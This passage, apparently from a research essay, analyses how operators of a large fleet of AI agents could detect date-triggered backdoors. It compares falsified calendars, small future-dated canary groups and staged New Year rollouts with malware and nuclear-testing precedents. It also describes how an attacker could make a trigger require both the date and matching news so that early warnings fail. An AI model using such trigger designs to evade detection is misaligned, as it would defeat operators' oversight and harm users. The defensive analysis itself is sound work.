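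Even if 99% of instances learned the real date, the remaining 10,000 would probably produce a detection within two weeks. The operator therefore needs to hide the date from only a small part of the fleet to get a warning, but from nearly all of it to spread out the failures.

### An attacker who adapts

An attacker who expects false dates could train the backdoor to look for a second sign of the date, such as news from 2029. The table shows how different rules would work with the original offsets of up to two years either way. It assumes every instance sees matching news on 1 January 2029.

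| What the trigger requires | Fire before 1 January 2029 | Fire on that day | Fire later |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stated date | 50% | Under 0.1% | 50% |
| Either the stated date or matching news | 50% | 50% | None |
| Both the stated date and matching news | None | 50% | 50% |
| Matching news alone | None | 100% | None |

Requiring both signs works well for the attacker. Instances with calendars ahead of the true date reach 2029 early but do not fire, because no matching news exists yet. The operator therefore gets no early warning, and 500,000 instances fire together when 2029 actually begins. The other instances begin firing at a rate of about 685 a day over the next two years, as their calendars reach 2029.

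Setting every calendar back would counter this rule. On 1 January 2029, only the roughly 1,368 instances with no offset would see both signs, and the rest would follow over the next two years. An attacker could respond by using the news alone, but would lose the precision of the stated date.

Researchers have already trained models to respond to combinations of cues. Matsuoka describes Back-Reveal, an attack in which pairs or triples of ordinary words made agents leak stored information. The combinations activated the backdoor more than 96% of the time on average, with a false alarm rate below 0.3%. A date line and a news story would be harder to combine than two words in a request, and the backdoor would not activate in an instance that reads no news. If only 60% of instances saw the news on the first day, the backdoor would activate in 300,000 instances together instead of 500,000.

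Older malware shows the same kind of adaptation. *Temporal Search* (Crandall, Wassermann and colleagues, 2006) examined Sober.X, a worm that carried a list of 40 outside time servers and requested the date from them instead of using the infected computer's clock. Changing the local clock would therefore not have delayed it.

Analysts stopped one part of the Sober.X attack without hiding the date. Months before the worm was due to download new instructions, they decoded it, worked out the download date and the web addresses it would use, and notified the companies that hosted those addresses. The companies then blocked anyone from registering them. Analysts have no comparably reliable way to read a trigger date out of a model's weights.

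### A small group with future dates

Since a few instances are enough for a warning, the operator could give future dates to a small group and the true date to the rest. FireEye's patent *Detecting delayed activation malware using a run-time monitoring agent and time-dilation logic* applies this idea to ordinary software. It describes a system that runs a suspect program in a virtual environment, intercepts its requests for the time, and returns a time much later than the real one.

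Suppose the operator sets 1,000 of the million instances two years ahead. All 1,000 reach 2029 on 2 January 2027. With the same 0.1% detection rate, the chance of catching at least one is 63% after one day and 86% after two.

| | Offsets of up to two years for the whole fleet | 1,000 instances set two years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Instances with a false date | Nearly 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance of detection after two days | 87% | 86% |
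| Instances that have fired by then | 1,370 | 1,000 |
| Start on 1 January 2029 if nobody detects the backdoor | About 685 | 999,000 |
| Start on that day if the trigger also requires news | About 500,000 | 1,000,000 |

The small group provides nearly the same warning while giving 99.9% of users the correct date, but it offers no protection if the warning fails. If each firing instance has only a one-in-a-million chance of being caught per day, the group has about a 52% chance of revealing the backdoor before 2029. The whole-fleet design has a 90% chance of revealing it within 82 days. Increasing the future-dated group to 10,000 instances would raise its chance of revealing the backdoor before 2029 to more than 99.9%.

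Better monitoring would help more than a larger group. An operator could afford to log every command, plant dummy credentials and have people review the results for a few instances, but not for a million. If this raised the daily chance of catching each firing instance to 10%, 20 future-dated instances would have an 88% chance of producing a warning on the first day. The operator could also assign the group to its own internal work, so that early failures wouldn't affect customers. The work must still resemble ordinary use, since an agent that would steal may not do so if it has access to nothing worth stealing.

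The operator should also start new conversations for this group with the future date already in place. Crandall and colleagues describe the Kama Sutra worm, which deleted files on the third day of each month but checked the date only once, 30 minutes after infection or a restart. An analyst who infected a computer on 1 January and then sped up its clock would have seen no deletions. The credential-stealing agent may have a similar limit, because it learned to steal in its first batch of commands. A test that changed the date halfway through a conversation could therefore miss the theft.

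A group set exactly two years ahead would not reveal a trigger for a later year until the group's date reached that year. The operator could instead divide 1,000 instances evenly among the next ten years. An equality trigger for any one of those years would then fire in 100 instances. If each of these had a 0.1% daily chance of revealing the trigger, the overall chance of detection would reach 95% after 30 days.

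Nuclear engineers stagger tests to find shared faults sooner. If four backup parts each need a test every four months, testing one part a month could reveal a fault common to all four within a month, whereas testing them together could leave it hidden for four. *Multi-Group Staggered Tests for Highly Redundant Systems* applies this to a reactor protection system with too many parts to stagger individually, and proposes staggering groups of parts instead. An operator could likewise stagger dates by group, giving the same date to instances that work on a shared project and therefore need the same calendar. Test timing also affects estimates of the risk of shared failures. Degonish (2026), in *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates*, notes that guidance on a standard model of these failures in US nuclear plants distinguishes between staggered and non-staggered testing.

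Software companies use a related procedure, staged rollout, for new features. Under the framework in *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019), a company releases a feature to a small share of users, monitors the results continuously, and then expands the release. *Automating Staged Rollout with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents a model in which a failure at an early stage causes less downtime than one at a later stage. It also suggests that no single schedule is best for every product, since the right pace depends on how quickly testers find defects.

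An ordinary staged rollout of a new model would not reveal a trigger for 2029 if every stage ended before then, but an operator could also introduce the new year in stages. On 1 December 2028, it could set the date 31 days ahead for 1,000 instances, putting them in 2029 while the rest of the fleet is still in December. If each firing instance had a 0.1% chance of being detected each day, the operator would almost certainly catch at least one before the real New Year. If nothing happened in the first two weeks, it could move another 1% of the fleet ahead, then 10%. No instance's date would be wrong by more than about a month, but the operator would have only a few weeks to respond and would need to repeat the procedure every year.
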